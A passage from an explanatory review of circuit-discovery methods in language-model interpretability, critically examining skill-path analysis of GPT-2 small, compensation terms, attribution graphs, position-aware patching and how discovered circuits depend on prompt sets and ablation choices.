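To deal with non-transitivity, the preprint also proposes that researchers can conclude that A affects C if they verify that A affects B, that B affects C, and that A affects C through B. These conditions show that A affects C along one path, but not that C depends on A overall. In the example C = B − A, all three conditions hold, yet changing A leaves C unchanged.

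### Why linearity helps

If a model were linear, its output would be a sum with one term per path, and removing a path would mean deleting its term. Elhage and colleagues showed that attention-only models come close to this, because each head is a linear function of its input once the attention weights are fixed. Multiplying out the layers of a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms: one for the direct path, 24 for paths through one head, and 144 for paths through two.

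However, fixing the attention weights leaves out part of the induction mechanism. The previous-token head matters because its tag changes the induction head's keys, and therefore where that head attends. With the weights fixed, the expansion doesn't show this effect. Its term for the path through both heads describes only what the induction head copies from the tag through its values.

MLPs cause another difficulty because they are nonlinear. If a head and the residual stream both feed an MLP, there is no obvious way to divide the MLP's output between them.

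### Splitting a layer into 29 terms

Chen and colleagues solve this by adding a correction, called a compensation term. If m is the MLP, X the layer's input and a the output of one attention head, then

m(X + a) = m(X) + m(a) + compensation

and the compensation term is whatever makes the two sides equal. With 12 heads there are two such terms. One corrects for adding the heads to each other, and the other for adding them to X. Each layer of GPT-2 small then becomes a sum of 29 terms.

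| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | The layer's input X, passed on unchanged |
| 1–12 | The output of each attention head |
| 13 | The MLP's response to X alone |
| 14–25 | The MLP's response to each head's output alone |
| 26 | The MLP's response to all heads together, minus terms 14–25 |
| 27 | The MLP's response to X and all heads together, minus its response to X alone and its response to all heads together |
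| 28 | Biases |

Terms 1 to 25 are called functional components. Each reads from the residual stream and returns something learned in training. An attention head followed by the MLP counts as one component, so the MLP's response to one head can be on a different path from its response to another.

The sum is exact, and Chen and colleagues take this to mean that findings about the graph accurately reflect the original model. But exactness doesn't show that the separate terms correspond to separate mechanisms, because the same correction would make the sum exact for any function, however strongly its inputs interact.

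A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the MLP is a single ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The layer's input is 2 and the head's output is −1, so the true response to their sum is 1. The response to the input alone is 2 and the response to the head alone is 0, so the compensation is −1.

| Intervention | Response to the input | Response to the head | Compensation | MLP output |
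|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Remove the head's own term | 2 | removed | −1 | 1 |
| Remove the head from the MLP's input | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the head's own term doesn't change the output, but removing the head from the MLP's input changes it by 1. The head's whole effect on the MLP is in the compensation term. GPT-2 uses a smoother function called GELU, but the result is similar. With the same inputs, removing the head's own term changes the output by 0.16, and removing the head from the MLP's input changes it by 1.11.

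Chen and colleagues never ablate the compensation terms. They explain in the preprint that these terms would be zero only if pruning left the MLP with at most one input, which is unlikely, so they assume that all edges of the compensation terms always exist. A search on this graph can therefore remove a head's path to the MLP as unimportant while the head still acts through the compensation terms.

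This is closely related to the difference between the NIE and the PIE. If we use zero as the counterfactual value for both the input and the head, the head's NIE on the MLP's output is 1 − 2 = −1, its PIE is 0 and INT is −1. The head's own term equals the PIE, and the compensation equals INT. Ablating only the head's own term therefore measures the head's effect on its own and leaves the interaction in place.

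Layer normalisation probably makes the compensation terms larger. The published formulas normalise each head's output separately before it enters the MLP, which rescales it to a standard size. Making a head's output a hundred times smaller would therefore barely change its term, even though the head would then have little effect on the real MLP. The compensation terms have to correct for this difference.

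The split also makes only the layer's output a sum. The next layer's MLP still takes all the earlier terms together, and its response to them isn't the sum of its responses to each one. Suppose two earlier terms, 2 and −1, feed term 13 of the next layer, and the MLP is again a ReLU. Removing the −1 raises the response from 1 to 2, and removing the 2 lowers it from 1 to 0. These changes add up to zero, yet removing both terms lowers the response by 1. Chen and colleagues' claim that ablating one path doesn't affect components outside it holds for the terms within a layer, but paths can still interact when they meet in a later layer.

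### Too many paths to test

A path through this graph includes one of 26 terms (0 to 25) in each of 12 layers, so there are 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths. That is roughly 4,000 times as many as the 23 trillion in GPT-2 small without MLPs. At a thousand runs per second, testing each path once on a single prompt would take about three million years. The graph has only 44,616 possible edges, so Chen and colleagues prune edges first, then look for paths among those that remain.

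Pruning alone leaves too many paths to examine. In a comparison of search strategies on 1,000 short texts, the researchers' default search removed about 69% of the connections. If the removals were spread evenly, more than 100 billion paths through all 12 layers would remain. The researchers therefore select among the remaining paths by comparing prompts with and without the skill.

Brunello and colleagues search for paths directly instead of pruning edges. Their method starts at the output and extends each partial path backwards one component at a time, as long as its effect stays above a threshold. It assumes that a complete path contributes at most as much as the part already found. This assumption saves a great deal of time, but it can fail when effects cancel. In the example C = B − A, patching all of A's influence on C gives zero, although each of the two complete paths has an effect.

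On IOI in GPT-2 small, the search found 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also used the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues to measure how far the resulting circuits depart from the full model, where 0 is a perfect match. Using counterfactual values, their method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small, the same as exact edge patching. On a Qwen2.5 model it scored 0.57, while a random ranking scored 0.72 and integrated gradients scored 0.01. They suspect that their search found too few edges in the larger model. The benchmark only accepts edge scores, so they gave each edge the sum of the scores of all paths through it. The benchmark results are therefore only indirect evidence about the paths.

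*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) speeds up path patching between heads by first discarding unpromising heads. It scores each head by its weights and by how much its activations differ between the clean and counterfactual prompts, then adds the heads kept by an ordinary pruning method. This removes 56% of the search space on average and reduces the computation needed for path patching by 60 to 93%. Path patching is still needed because pruning alone produced larger circuits at the same performance.

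The score depends on what the counterfactual prompt changes. In their induction example, the clean prompt is "Today, Claire visited the library. There Cl", and the model should continue with "aire". The counterfactual prompt differs only in its last token, which is "Tr" instead of "Cl", so the tag on the first "aire" is identical in both runs. Patching therefore can't detect the tag, as in the earlier example where only the second A changed. The contrastive score can't detect it either.

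### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, describes a different way to obtain linear paths. The method trains a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using sparse features, then substitutes this network for the MLPs to form a replacement model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, applies the method to a production model.

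For a given prompt, researchers fix the attention weights and layer normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original model, and add an error term wherever the replacement model's output differs from the original's. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Drawing these contributions as weighted edges gives an attribution graph, in which researchers can follow linear paths from the prompt to the answer.

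The error terms, like the compensation terms of Chen and colleagues, make the sum exact, but their contents remain unexplained. An attribution graph applies to one prompt, while Chen and colleagues look for paths that recur across many. The features are usually easier to interpret than whole heads and MLPs. But because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't show the central step of induction, in which a previous-token head makes an induction head attend to the right token. It can still show what the induction head passes on.

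### Paths between positions

The previous-token skill moves information from one position to the next, so a path that represents it should show where the information starts and ends. Each of Chen and colleagues' 29 terms covers all positions at once, so a path through a particular head in layer 2 could reflect attention to the previous token, the first token, or some other token.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that ignoring positions also distorts attribution scores. Adding up an edge's scores over all positions can hide the edge if scores with opposite signs cancel. It can also favour an edge with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the top 1% of edges selected with and without this cancellation differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for selections made the same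 way from different data.

Their method, PEAP, gives each component a separate node at every position and adds edges between positions. To score the connection from an earlier position to a head at the current one, it replaces the key or value at the earlier position, or the query at the current position, for that connection only. It then recomputes the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient of the final output, so the attention weights are exact and the gradient approximates only the later part of the model.

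This partly solves an earlier problem. On "START A B C A", with the same invented numbers as before, ordinary attribution patching predicted that removing the tag from B's key would lower the logit of B by 0.29, but the true drop was 3.95. PEAP gets 3.95 for the edge from that key to the induction head because it recomputes the attention. But the edge from the previous-token head to the key lies within one position, where PEAP still uses the ordinary gradient and would predict 0.29. PEAP could therefore find the position the induction head attends to but miss the previous-token head that supplied the tag.

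Haklay and colleagues first tested PEAP on prompts with the same number of tokens, like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The circuits were about as faithful as those from a search that ignores token positions, but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. To handle prompts of different lengths, as in ordinary text, they divided each one into labelled spans, such as the subject and the first year, and added up the scores within each span. When a language model labelled the spans, the circuits were about as faithful as those from spans designed by people.

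For induction, a researcher could label the first A, the B after it and the second A, and combine prompts in which the distance between the two As varies. The previous-token step would then appear as an edge from the first A to B. The rest of the prompt would still have to go into longer spans, where scores with opposite signs can also cancel.

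## What the skill-path experiments found

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for the paths behind three skills: the previous-token skill, induction, and in-context learning. They use "in-context learning" to mean continuing a pattern set by worked examples. They gathered more than 10,000 prompts from public datasets. The in-context learning prompts come from four tasks: judging film reviews, counting objects, answering factual questions, and reasoning about coloured objects.

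The researchers also made two altered versions of each prompt. The background text lacks the skill, and the self text is used to test what the model predicts from the last token alone. They pruned the graph separately for all three versions. A path counts as a skill path if, in a large enough share of cases, it remains for the original prompt but for neither altered version. A minimum share of 0.6 to 0.7 gave the best balance between the number of paths and output quality.

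Chen and colleagues examined the effect of removing the skill paths, which layers the paths run through, and how many edges the skills share. They used these measures because a faithfulness score can't test paths that are supposed to explain only part of the output. If the induction paths alone reproduced the model's answer, for example, they would contain more than induction.

### Removing a skill's paths

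The removal test used 500 prompts per skill or task and measured how often the top token matched the one in the original output. The table gives this share after each removal, with the number of removed paths in brackets.

| Prompts | Random (50) | Random (500) | Previous-token (325) | Induction (466) | In-context learning (537–622) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
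| Induction | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Film reviews | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Counting objects | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Factual questions | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00–0.02 |

On the previous-token prompts, removing 500 random paths leaves the top token unchanged in about 115 of 500 cases, while removing the 325 previous-token paths leaves it unchanged in only about 5. The number of paths removed can't explain this difference, since the smaller set has the larger effect.

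However, removing fifty random paths also changes the top token on roughly half the prompts. If the pruned graph contains billions of paths, as the earlier estimate suggests, removing fifty should have little effect. Perhaps removing a path also cuts edges that many other paths use, in which case the test measures the effect of deleting edges more than the effect of deleting paths.

The random sets are also a fairly easy comparison. Chen and colleagues selected the skill paths because they recur across many prompts, and a path that recurs is more likely to be important for something. A stricter test would be to remove the same number of paths that recur because of the background or the last token. Chen and colleagues report finding many such paths in the original circuits.

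The test also starts from the pruned graph instead of the full model. Pruning may already have deleted components that would compensate for a loss, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit. Paths that are necessary in the pruned graph may therefore not be necessary in the full model.

A change in the top token doesn't always mean that the model has lost the skill. On "Generate a question with a", removing induction should make "question" less likely, but "question" could remain the top token if the rest of the sentence still makes it likely enough. It could also stop being the top token because the removal damaged something unrelated. The measure is even less direct for the previous-token skill, which doesn't favour any particular continuation.

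Chen and colleagues plot the model's outputs using t-SNE, which places similar outputs close together. After they remove a skill's paths, the outputs move towards those for the background and self texts. This suggests that the model behaves as if the skill were missing, rather than breaking down. But t-SNE distorts distances, so the plot can't show how close the outputs are. Computing the KL divergence between the two sets of outputs would be a better test.

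### Whether the paths are specific to a skill

The removal table gives no evidence that the paths are specific to one skill. Whichever skill's paths are removed, few prompts of any kind keep the same top token, and the highest share among the 36 results is 8%. For example, removing the paths for counting objects leaves the top token unchanged on only 1% of the previous-token prompts.

We would expect these results if complex skills contain simple ones, because removing a complex skill would also remove the simple skill inside it, and removing the simple skill would disable the complex skill that depends on it. But the results would look the same if all six sets contained a few paths that GPT-2 small needs for almost any text.

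In a further, more informative test, Chen and colleagues removed only the paths of one skill that another skill doesn't share, and accuracy stayed at about 0.8 to 1.0. The damage in the table therefore seems to come mainly from the shared paths. If about a quarter of the 466 induction paths are not previous-token paths, as the overlap between the two skills' edges might suggest, the test removed about 120 induction paths. That would be less harmful than removing 50 random paths, which is good evidence that the unshared paths are specific. The test doesn't show whether the shared paths carry the simpler skill or something more general.

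### How far the pruned graph is from the model

Chen and colleagues split each layer into 29 terms, but this split is exact only before pruning. The pruned graph still produces the same top token as the model, but its output has a KL divergence of about 10 from the model's.

This is a very large difference. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an output that gave every token the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8 (using natural logarithms) from the model's. Bhaskar and colleagues measured KL divergences below 1 for both Edge Pruning and ACDC on IOI, though they used much smaller circuits and a different kind of ablation.

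The top token can stay the same despite such a change. Suppose the model gives its top token, "question", a probability of 0.30, and the pruned graph gives it almost 1, leaving only one in four million for all other tokens together. The KL divergence is then about 10, because the graph has removed almost all of the 0.70 probability that the model gave to the other tokens.

A comment on the forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that such a graph could also mislead, because a search that can set many nodes of a large graph to zero or to their averages can produce almost any output by choosing removals whose effects cancel out. The commenter reports seeing this in other pruned graphs and suggests removing nodes at random or only partly instead. Skill-path graphs could have the same problem. If their remaining edges balance one another, that would also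 explain why removing 50 random paths changes so many answers.

It is also unclear which search produced the published numbers. The preprint's search sets edges to zero and checks the top token, while the published version uses ACDC, but the main tables in both are identical. Two such different searches are unlikely to agree to two decimal places on every entry, so the tables probably come from the preprint's search.

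The pruned graphs' accuracy of 1.00 before any removal also supports this. A search that restores every edge whose removal changes the top token guarantees this accuracy, but ACDC does not. The published description of ACDC also says, apparently by mistake, that the search eliminates components that cause significant changes in the output, when it actually keeps those and removes the others.

### Stratification

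Chen and colleagues conclude that simple skills lie in earlier layers and complex skills in later ones (stratification). They also conclude that complex skills build on simple ones and contain their paths (inclusiveness).

For stratification, they list the components that receive more than ten skill paths, which they call key receivers. They place the previous-token skill in layers 0 to 2, induction in layers 0 to 6, and in-context learning in nearly all layers. The table, calculated from their list, gives the number of key receivers in each group of layers. Layer 0 has no key receivers because no layer comes before it.

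| Skill or task | Layers 1–2 | Layers 3–6 | Layers 7–10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Induction | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Film reviews | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Counting objects | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Coloured objects | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Apart from the last layer, the receivers for previous-token paths stop at layer 2 and those for induction at layer 6, while those for in-context learning continue to layer 10. Even so, in three of the four in-context learning tasks, about 70% of the key receivers are in layers 1 to 6. The tasks also differ considerably, so the layers depend on the task as well as the skill.

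The stated ranges leave out the last layer, layer 11, where the two key receivers for both the previous-token skill and induction are the first head and the MLP's response to that head. These receivers may matter less than they seem, because later components can receive many more paths. A component in layer 1 can receive at most 26 paths, but one in layer 2 can receive 728, and the number keeps growing steeply. This also makes it more impressive that the previous-token receivers are concentrated in layers 1 and 2.

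Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with five ways of pruning the graph: ACDC, Edge Pruning, EAP, DiscoGP and causal scrubbing, which tests a proposed circuit by inserting activations from other prompts. With ACDC, DiscoGP and causal scrubbing, the previous-token receivers are almost all in layers 1 and 2, and the induction receivers are in layers 1 to 6. Edge Pruning and EAP show only the general tendency. The figure with these results covers only layers 1 to 10, so it omits the exceptions in layer 11.

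The paper concludes that the first three methods are better suited to revealing stratification. But stratification is the claim being tested, so it can't also be the standard for choosing a method. The paper attributes DiscoGP's clear pattern to continuous optimisation, but this explanation doesn't fit well because Edge Pruning also trains its masks by gradient descent. The results show only that three of the five searches found a sharp division between layers and two found a blurred one.

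Some ordering of skills by layer is unavoidable because a component can only read the output of earlier layers. An induction head that uses a previous-token head's output, for example, must come after it. Earlier studies of individual heads offer a way to check the stronger claim that the previous-token skill lies almost entirely in the first three layers.

### Comparison with the known heads

Chen and colleagues number the heads in each layer from 1 instead of 0, so head 4.11 is component 12 of layer 4, and the MLP's response to it is component 25. The table shows whether the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified are among Chen and colleagues' key receivers.

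| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Components | Key receiver for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Previous token | 3 and 16 of layer 2 | none |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 12 and 25 of layer 4 | Induction |
| 5.5 | Induction | 6 and 19 of layer 5 | none |
| 6.9 | Induction | 10 and 23 of layer 6 | none |
| 5.8 | "Fuzzy" induction | 9 and 22 of layer 5 | none |
| 5.9 | "Fuzzy" induction | 10 and 23 of layer 5 | Counting objects, factual questions |

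In the usual numbering, the key receivers for induction in layers 5 and 6 are heads 5.10 and 6.4. None of the four induction heads is a key receiver for induction, and neither of the two known previous-token heads is a key receiver for the previous-token skill.

Head 4.11 is the only match that supports the standard account, in which induction depends on a previous-token head. But because it is in layer 4, it also counts against the claim that the previous-token skill stops at layer 2.

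This comparison is limited because a head can lie on skill paths without receiving more than ten of them, so the missing heads may still be in the complete skill graphs. Also, Wang and colleagues chose their heads by attention scores on random tokens and by their role in one task, while Chen and colleagues used ordinary text, where other heads may perform similar functions.

Still, head 5.5 ranks near the top both by induction score and by NIE on IOI with unrelated names, so a method for finding the induction skill should probably rank it highly. Heads 5.10 and 6.4 would be easy to test on repeated random tokens. If they don't attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, the paths through them must carry something other than induction in the usual sense.

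The evidence for stratification is therefore stronger for the overall range of layers than for individual components. The induction range includes layers 5 and 6, where the known heads are, but the paths concentrate on other heads in those layers.

### Inclusiveness

To test whether skills contain one another, Chen and colleagues measured what share of one skill's edges also belongs to another. They used the film-review task for in-context learning. As a control, they added the greater-than task, which they assume needs the previous-token skill but neither induction nor in-context learning. The table gives the range over the five pruning methods, then the result for skill paths with ACDC.

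| Edges compared | Ordinary circuits | Skill paths | Skill paths with ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction edges also in previous-token | 0.05–0.19 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.74 |
| In-context learning edges also in previous-token | 0.05–0.14 | 0.68–0.81 | 0.81 |
| In-context learning edges also in induction | 0.15–0.18 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.63 |
| Greater-than edges also in previous-token | 0.08–0.18 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.68 |
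| Greater-than edges also in induction | 0.05–0.15 | 0.04–0.17 | 0.13 |
| Greater-than edges also in in-context learning | 0.05–0.12 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.11 |

This is the clearest result in favour of skill paths. For the related pairs in the first three rows, the average overlap is 0.72 with skill paths and 0.13 with ordinary circuits. For the two pairs that should be unrelated, it is about 0.1 with either. Skill paths distinguish related skills from unrelated ones with all five pruning methods, while ordinary circuits barely do, so the improvement must come from the comparison with the altered prompts.

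The greater-than control is imperfect. If each pair of digits is one token, a prompt ending in "1517 to 15" has the form "A B … A", and induction would predict "17" again. That answer is wrong, but the model's induction heads may still be active. The low overlap could mean that GPT-2 small doesn't use induction here, or that the skill paths miss it.

A more serious problem is that a high overlap doesn't show that the complex skill contains the simple one. Chen and colleagues define overlap as the share of the complex skill's edges that the simple skill also has. To show containment, they would need the share of the simple skill's edges that the complex skill also has. For example, if the previous-token skill had 1,000 edges and induction had 100, an overlap of 0.74 would mean that induction contains only 74 of the previous-token skill's 1,000 edges.

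The experiments' own figures show that induction does not contain the entire previous-token skill. If it did, every previous-token edge would also be an induction edge. With ACDC, at least 68% of the greater-than edges would then be induction edges, but the measured share is 13%. At least 81% of the in-context learning edges would also be induction edges, but the measured share is 63%. Both measured shares are below the required minimum with all five pruning methods.

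Suppose induction and greater-than each have 100 edges. According to the ACDC figures, the previous-token skill shares 74 edges with induction and 68 with greater-than, and at most 13 edges belong to all three. The previous-token skill then has at least 74 + 68 − 13 = 129 edges, and induction contains at most 57% of them. Induction and greater-than would therefore use largely different parts of the previous-token skill, instead of both containing one common mechanism.

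Chen and colleagues measure overlap in edges, and several paths can share an edge. If they measured it in paths, 74% of the 466 induction paths would be 345 and 81% of the 589 film-review paths would be 477, both more than the 325 previous-token paths. The number of paths can grow much faster than the number of edges. If three successive layers have two components each, and every component connects to both components in the next layer, eight edges form eight complete paths. A fourth such layer adds only four edges but doubles the number of paths to 16.

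The figures are therefore possible only if the previous-token skill has at least 81% as many distinct edges as the film-review task, even though it has only 55% as many paths. Chen and colleagues state the direction of the overlap ratio twice. The opposite direction would support the conclusion better, because induction would then contain 74% of the previous-token edges. But the greater-than figures would fit that reading only if induction had more than three times as many edges as the previous-token skill, and it has only 1.4 times as many paths.

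The two conclusions are also in tension. If the previous-token skill lies mostly in layers 0 to 2, and 81% of the film-review edges belong to it, most film-review edges should lie in those layers too. Yet 15 of that task's 19 key receivers are in layer 3 or later. Both conclusions can be true if a few late edges carry very many paths, or if the previous-token skill has many scattered edges in later layers. In the second case, stratification would describe where the skill's paths concentrate but not where its edges are.

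### The test on a known circuit

Chen and colleagues also applied their method to IOI, whose circuit Wang and colleagues had already described. They looked for the paths of five skills: detecting duplicates, moving previous-token information, induction, inhibition and moving names. They report that the paths are nested in the same order as in the known circuit. For example, the induction paths include the previous-token paths, and the inhibition paths include the induction paths.

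This test supports a weaker and more plausible form of inclusiveness, in which some of the complex skill's paths begin with the simple skill's paths. The complex skill needn't include everything the simple skill does elsewhere. In the known circuit, previous-token heads feed induction heads, which feed S-inhibition heads. Any path that follows this chain to the S-inhibition heads therefore contains the shorter path to the induction heads.

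The test also shows that the method can recover relations researchers had found by other means. But IOI sentences follow a few templates, and the two-step structure was known in advance. Recovering such relations is harder on ordinary text, where the key receivers mostly differ from the known heads.

Chen and colleagues suggest that these relations could explain some of the model's mistakes. In their analysis of failed prompts, they trace failures at a complex skill to the failure of a basic skill it needs. This would help diagnose errors, but they acknowledge that they can't explain why some prompts fail to trigger a skill, because they haven't studied the representations inside the components.

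### Scope and cost

All these results come from three skills in one small model. Chen and colleagues justify using GPT-2 small by noting that many interpretability studies have used it, but accept that other models and skills remain to be tested. The layer ranges in particular may not hold in models with a different number of layers.

Search time is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. The time for one search grows with the square of the total number of components in the model. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Llama 3.1 8B, would have about 2.2 million possible edges, almost 50 times as many as GPT-2 small, and each run of the model would also take much longer.

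The method also needs many searches. The published version describes one circuit for every ten prompts, and each prompt has three variants, so 10,000 prompts require 3,000 searches. If each search tests every edge on ten prompts, that takes about 1.3 billion runs of GPT-2 small. A faster pruning method such as EAP would avoid most of these runs, but EAP was one of the two methods that showed stratification less clearly.

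No other group appears to have published a replication. The closest independent work is the path search by Brunello and colleagues, but it isn't designed to separate the skills within a task, so it can't confirm or refute stratification and inclusiveness.

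## How far a circuit depends on the prompts

Most circuit searches average over prompts. EAP-IG, for example, scores every edge on every prompt, averages each edge's scores and keeps the edges with the highest averages. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this assumes the model processes every prompt in the dataset in the same way. The search returns one circuit even if it doesn't. If GPT-2 small used some heads to continue repeated names and others to continue repeated phrases, a search on a mix of both kinds of prompt could return a circuit with parts of each, and researchers might call it "the induction circuit".

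The opposite mistake is also possible. Two searches can return different circuits even though the model uses the same mechanism both times.

### The test helps to define the circuit

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on the test used to measure it. They retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found to recover 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues got that figure by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages, treating each token position separately.

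| Change to the test | Share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when positions are kept separate |
| Insert values from other sentences instead of averages | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only specified ones | Lower |
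| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences that mention the giver first ("John and Mary … John") | Higher than when the recipient comes first |

A circuit's score even depends on whether you average over the prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3/3.5, or 86%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 133%, because the second prompt alone scores 200%. On the IOI sentences, this second method also gave much higher figures than the one Wang and colleagues used.

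Scores varied widely between prompts. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. Miller and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the model on average while failing on many single prompts, if scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low.

A tiny transformer with a known algorithm shows why no single test is correct. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses the position of each character, which it reads from the input embeddings. If a researcher replaces the embeddings this head reads with those of another text, the positions stay the same, so the edge from the input to the head seems unnecessary. If she replaces them with zeros, the position information is lost and the edge proves essential.

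Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods on this model, and none fully recovered the circuit they treated as correct. That circuit was the one for zero ablation, but the methods inserted values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges instead of nodes, as the third, ACDC, already did. They then used the circuit that fits the inserted values as the standard, and all three methods recovered it perfectly. A set of prompts therefore doesn't define a circuit until the researcher also chooses an ablation and an output measure.

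### Mixing two tasks on purpose

To test whether a search can merge two mechanisms, Rai and colleagues combined prompts from different tasks. The tasks were IOI, addition, completing repeated lists of names, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and should then name the object in one of the boxes. Rai and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left out tasks that a model couldn't do well enough.

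Each search used 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits in GPT-2 small.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Repeated lists | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The circuit found on the mixture does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Its scores don't show that each task's own circuit is nearly useless on the other task.

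Of the mixed circuit's edges, 27% are in both of the other circuits, 39% are only in the IOI circuit, 32% are only in the circuit for repeated lists, and 2% are in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit leaves out about a third of the IOI circuit's edges, yet it is no less faithful on IOI. Many edges in a circuit found for one task must therefore be replaceable, even for that task.

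The same thing happened for all ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, and for seven of nine with plain EAP. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so averaging can also hide a mechanism by leaving it out of the circuit. The proportion of prompts from each task also matters. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score when 30% of the prompts were IOI sentences, and matched it at 40%.

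### Variants of one task

Researchers rarely mix tasks by accident, but they often mix different forms of the same task. Rai and colleagues therefore made 32 variants of their four tasks. For example, they changed the number of people in an IOI sentence, or replaced "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y". They then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants.

A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts could explain. The table counts pairs of variants across all three models.

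| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs in the last column their strongest evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one in each model, match IOI with names against IOI with letters. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, since one mechanism may include the other or the two may partly overlap.

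But even the seven pairs are less conclusive than they seem. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on sentences with ordinary names scores 0.56 on sentences with letters, while the circuit found on letters scores 0.83. The ordinary-name prompts mixed sentences that mention the giver first with sentences that mention the recipient first. A circuit found only on giver-first sentences, also with ordinary names, scores 0.77 on letters. It also scores higher on the mixed prompts than the circuit found on them, 0.85 to 0.73.

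So a circuit found on names can explain most of the model's behaviour on letters. The low score of 0.56 seems to depend partly on which edges ranked highest in one search. The estimate of random variation doesn't include variation between searches, because it comes from resampling the test prompts without repeating the search.

The overlap between circuits doesn't settle the question either. Rai and colleagues measure it as the fraction of the two circuits' combined edges that appear in both. The median was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, although random circuits of that size would overlap by 0.026.

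### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the prompts into groups first and then finding a circuit for each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. In the version they tested:

1. EAP-IG scores every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, the method keeps the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. It compresses these sets to 20 numbers per prompt and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
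4. An ordinary search finds one circuit for each group.

The method groups prompts without task labels. On mixtures of about 1,000 prompts from several tasks, every group still contained prompts from only one task. There were seven groups each for GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5, and eleven for Llama.

These numbers are not counts of mechanisms. GPT-2's seven groups came from only two tasks, four from IOI and three from repeated lists. Within a single task, the statistical rule for choosing the number of groups produced far too many, with a median of ten for sets of two or three prompt variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set the number by hand to match the number of variants, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

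Within tasks, the method had mixed results. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, it put the two variants mostly into different groups. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits clearly explained different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups of prompts produced a similar division for two of the seven. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

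### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task and prompt format fixed and changed only the words, to see whether the circuits still differed. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model should then repeat the target, which is a form of induction.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data. The words in each prompt all came from one band or from a control set with words from all four. For each of these five conditions, the researchers ran ACDC three times in each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits in total.

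The circuits showed some signs of specialising by word frequency. Rarer words gave larger circuits in the four bigger models, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model). Repeated searches on a single band found different circuits. Only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band in the largest model, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts from another search.

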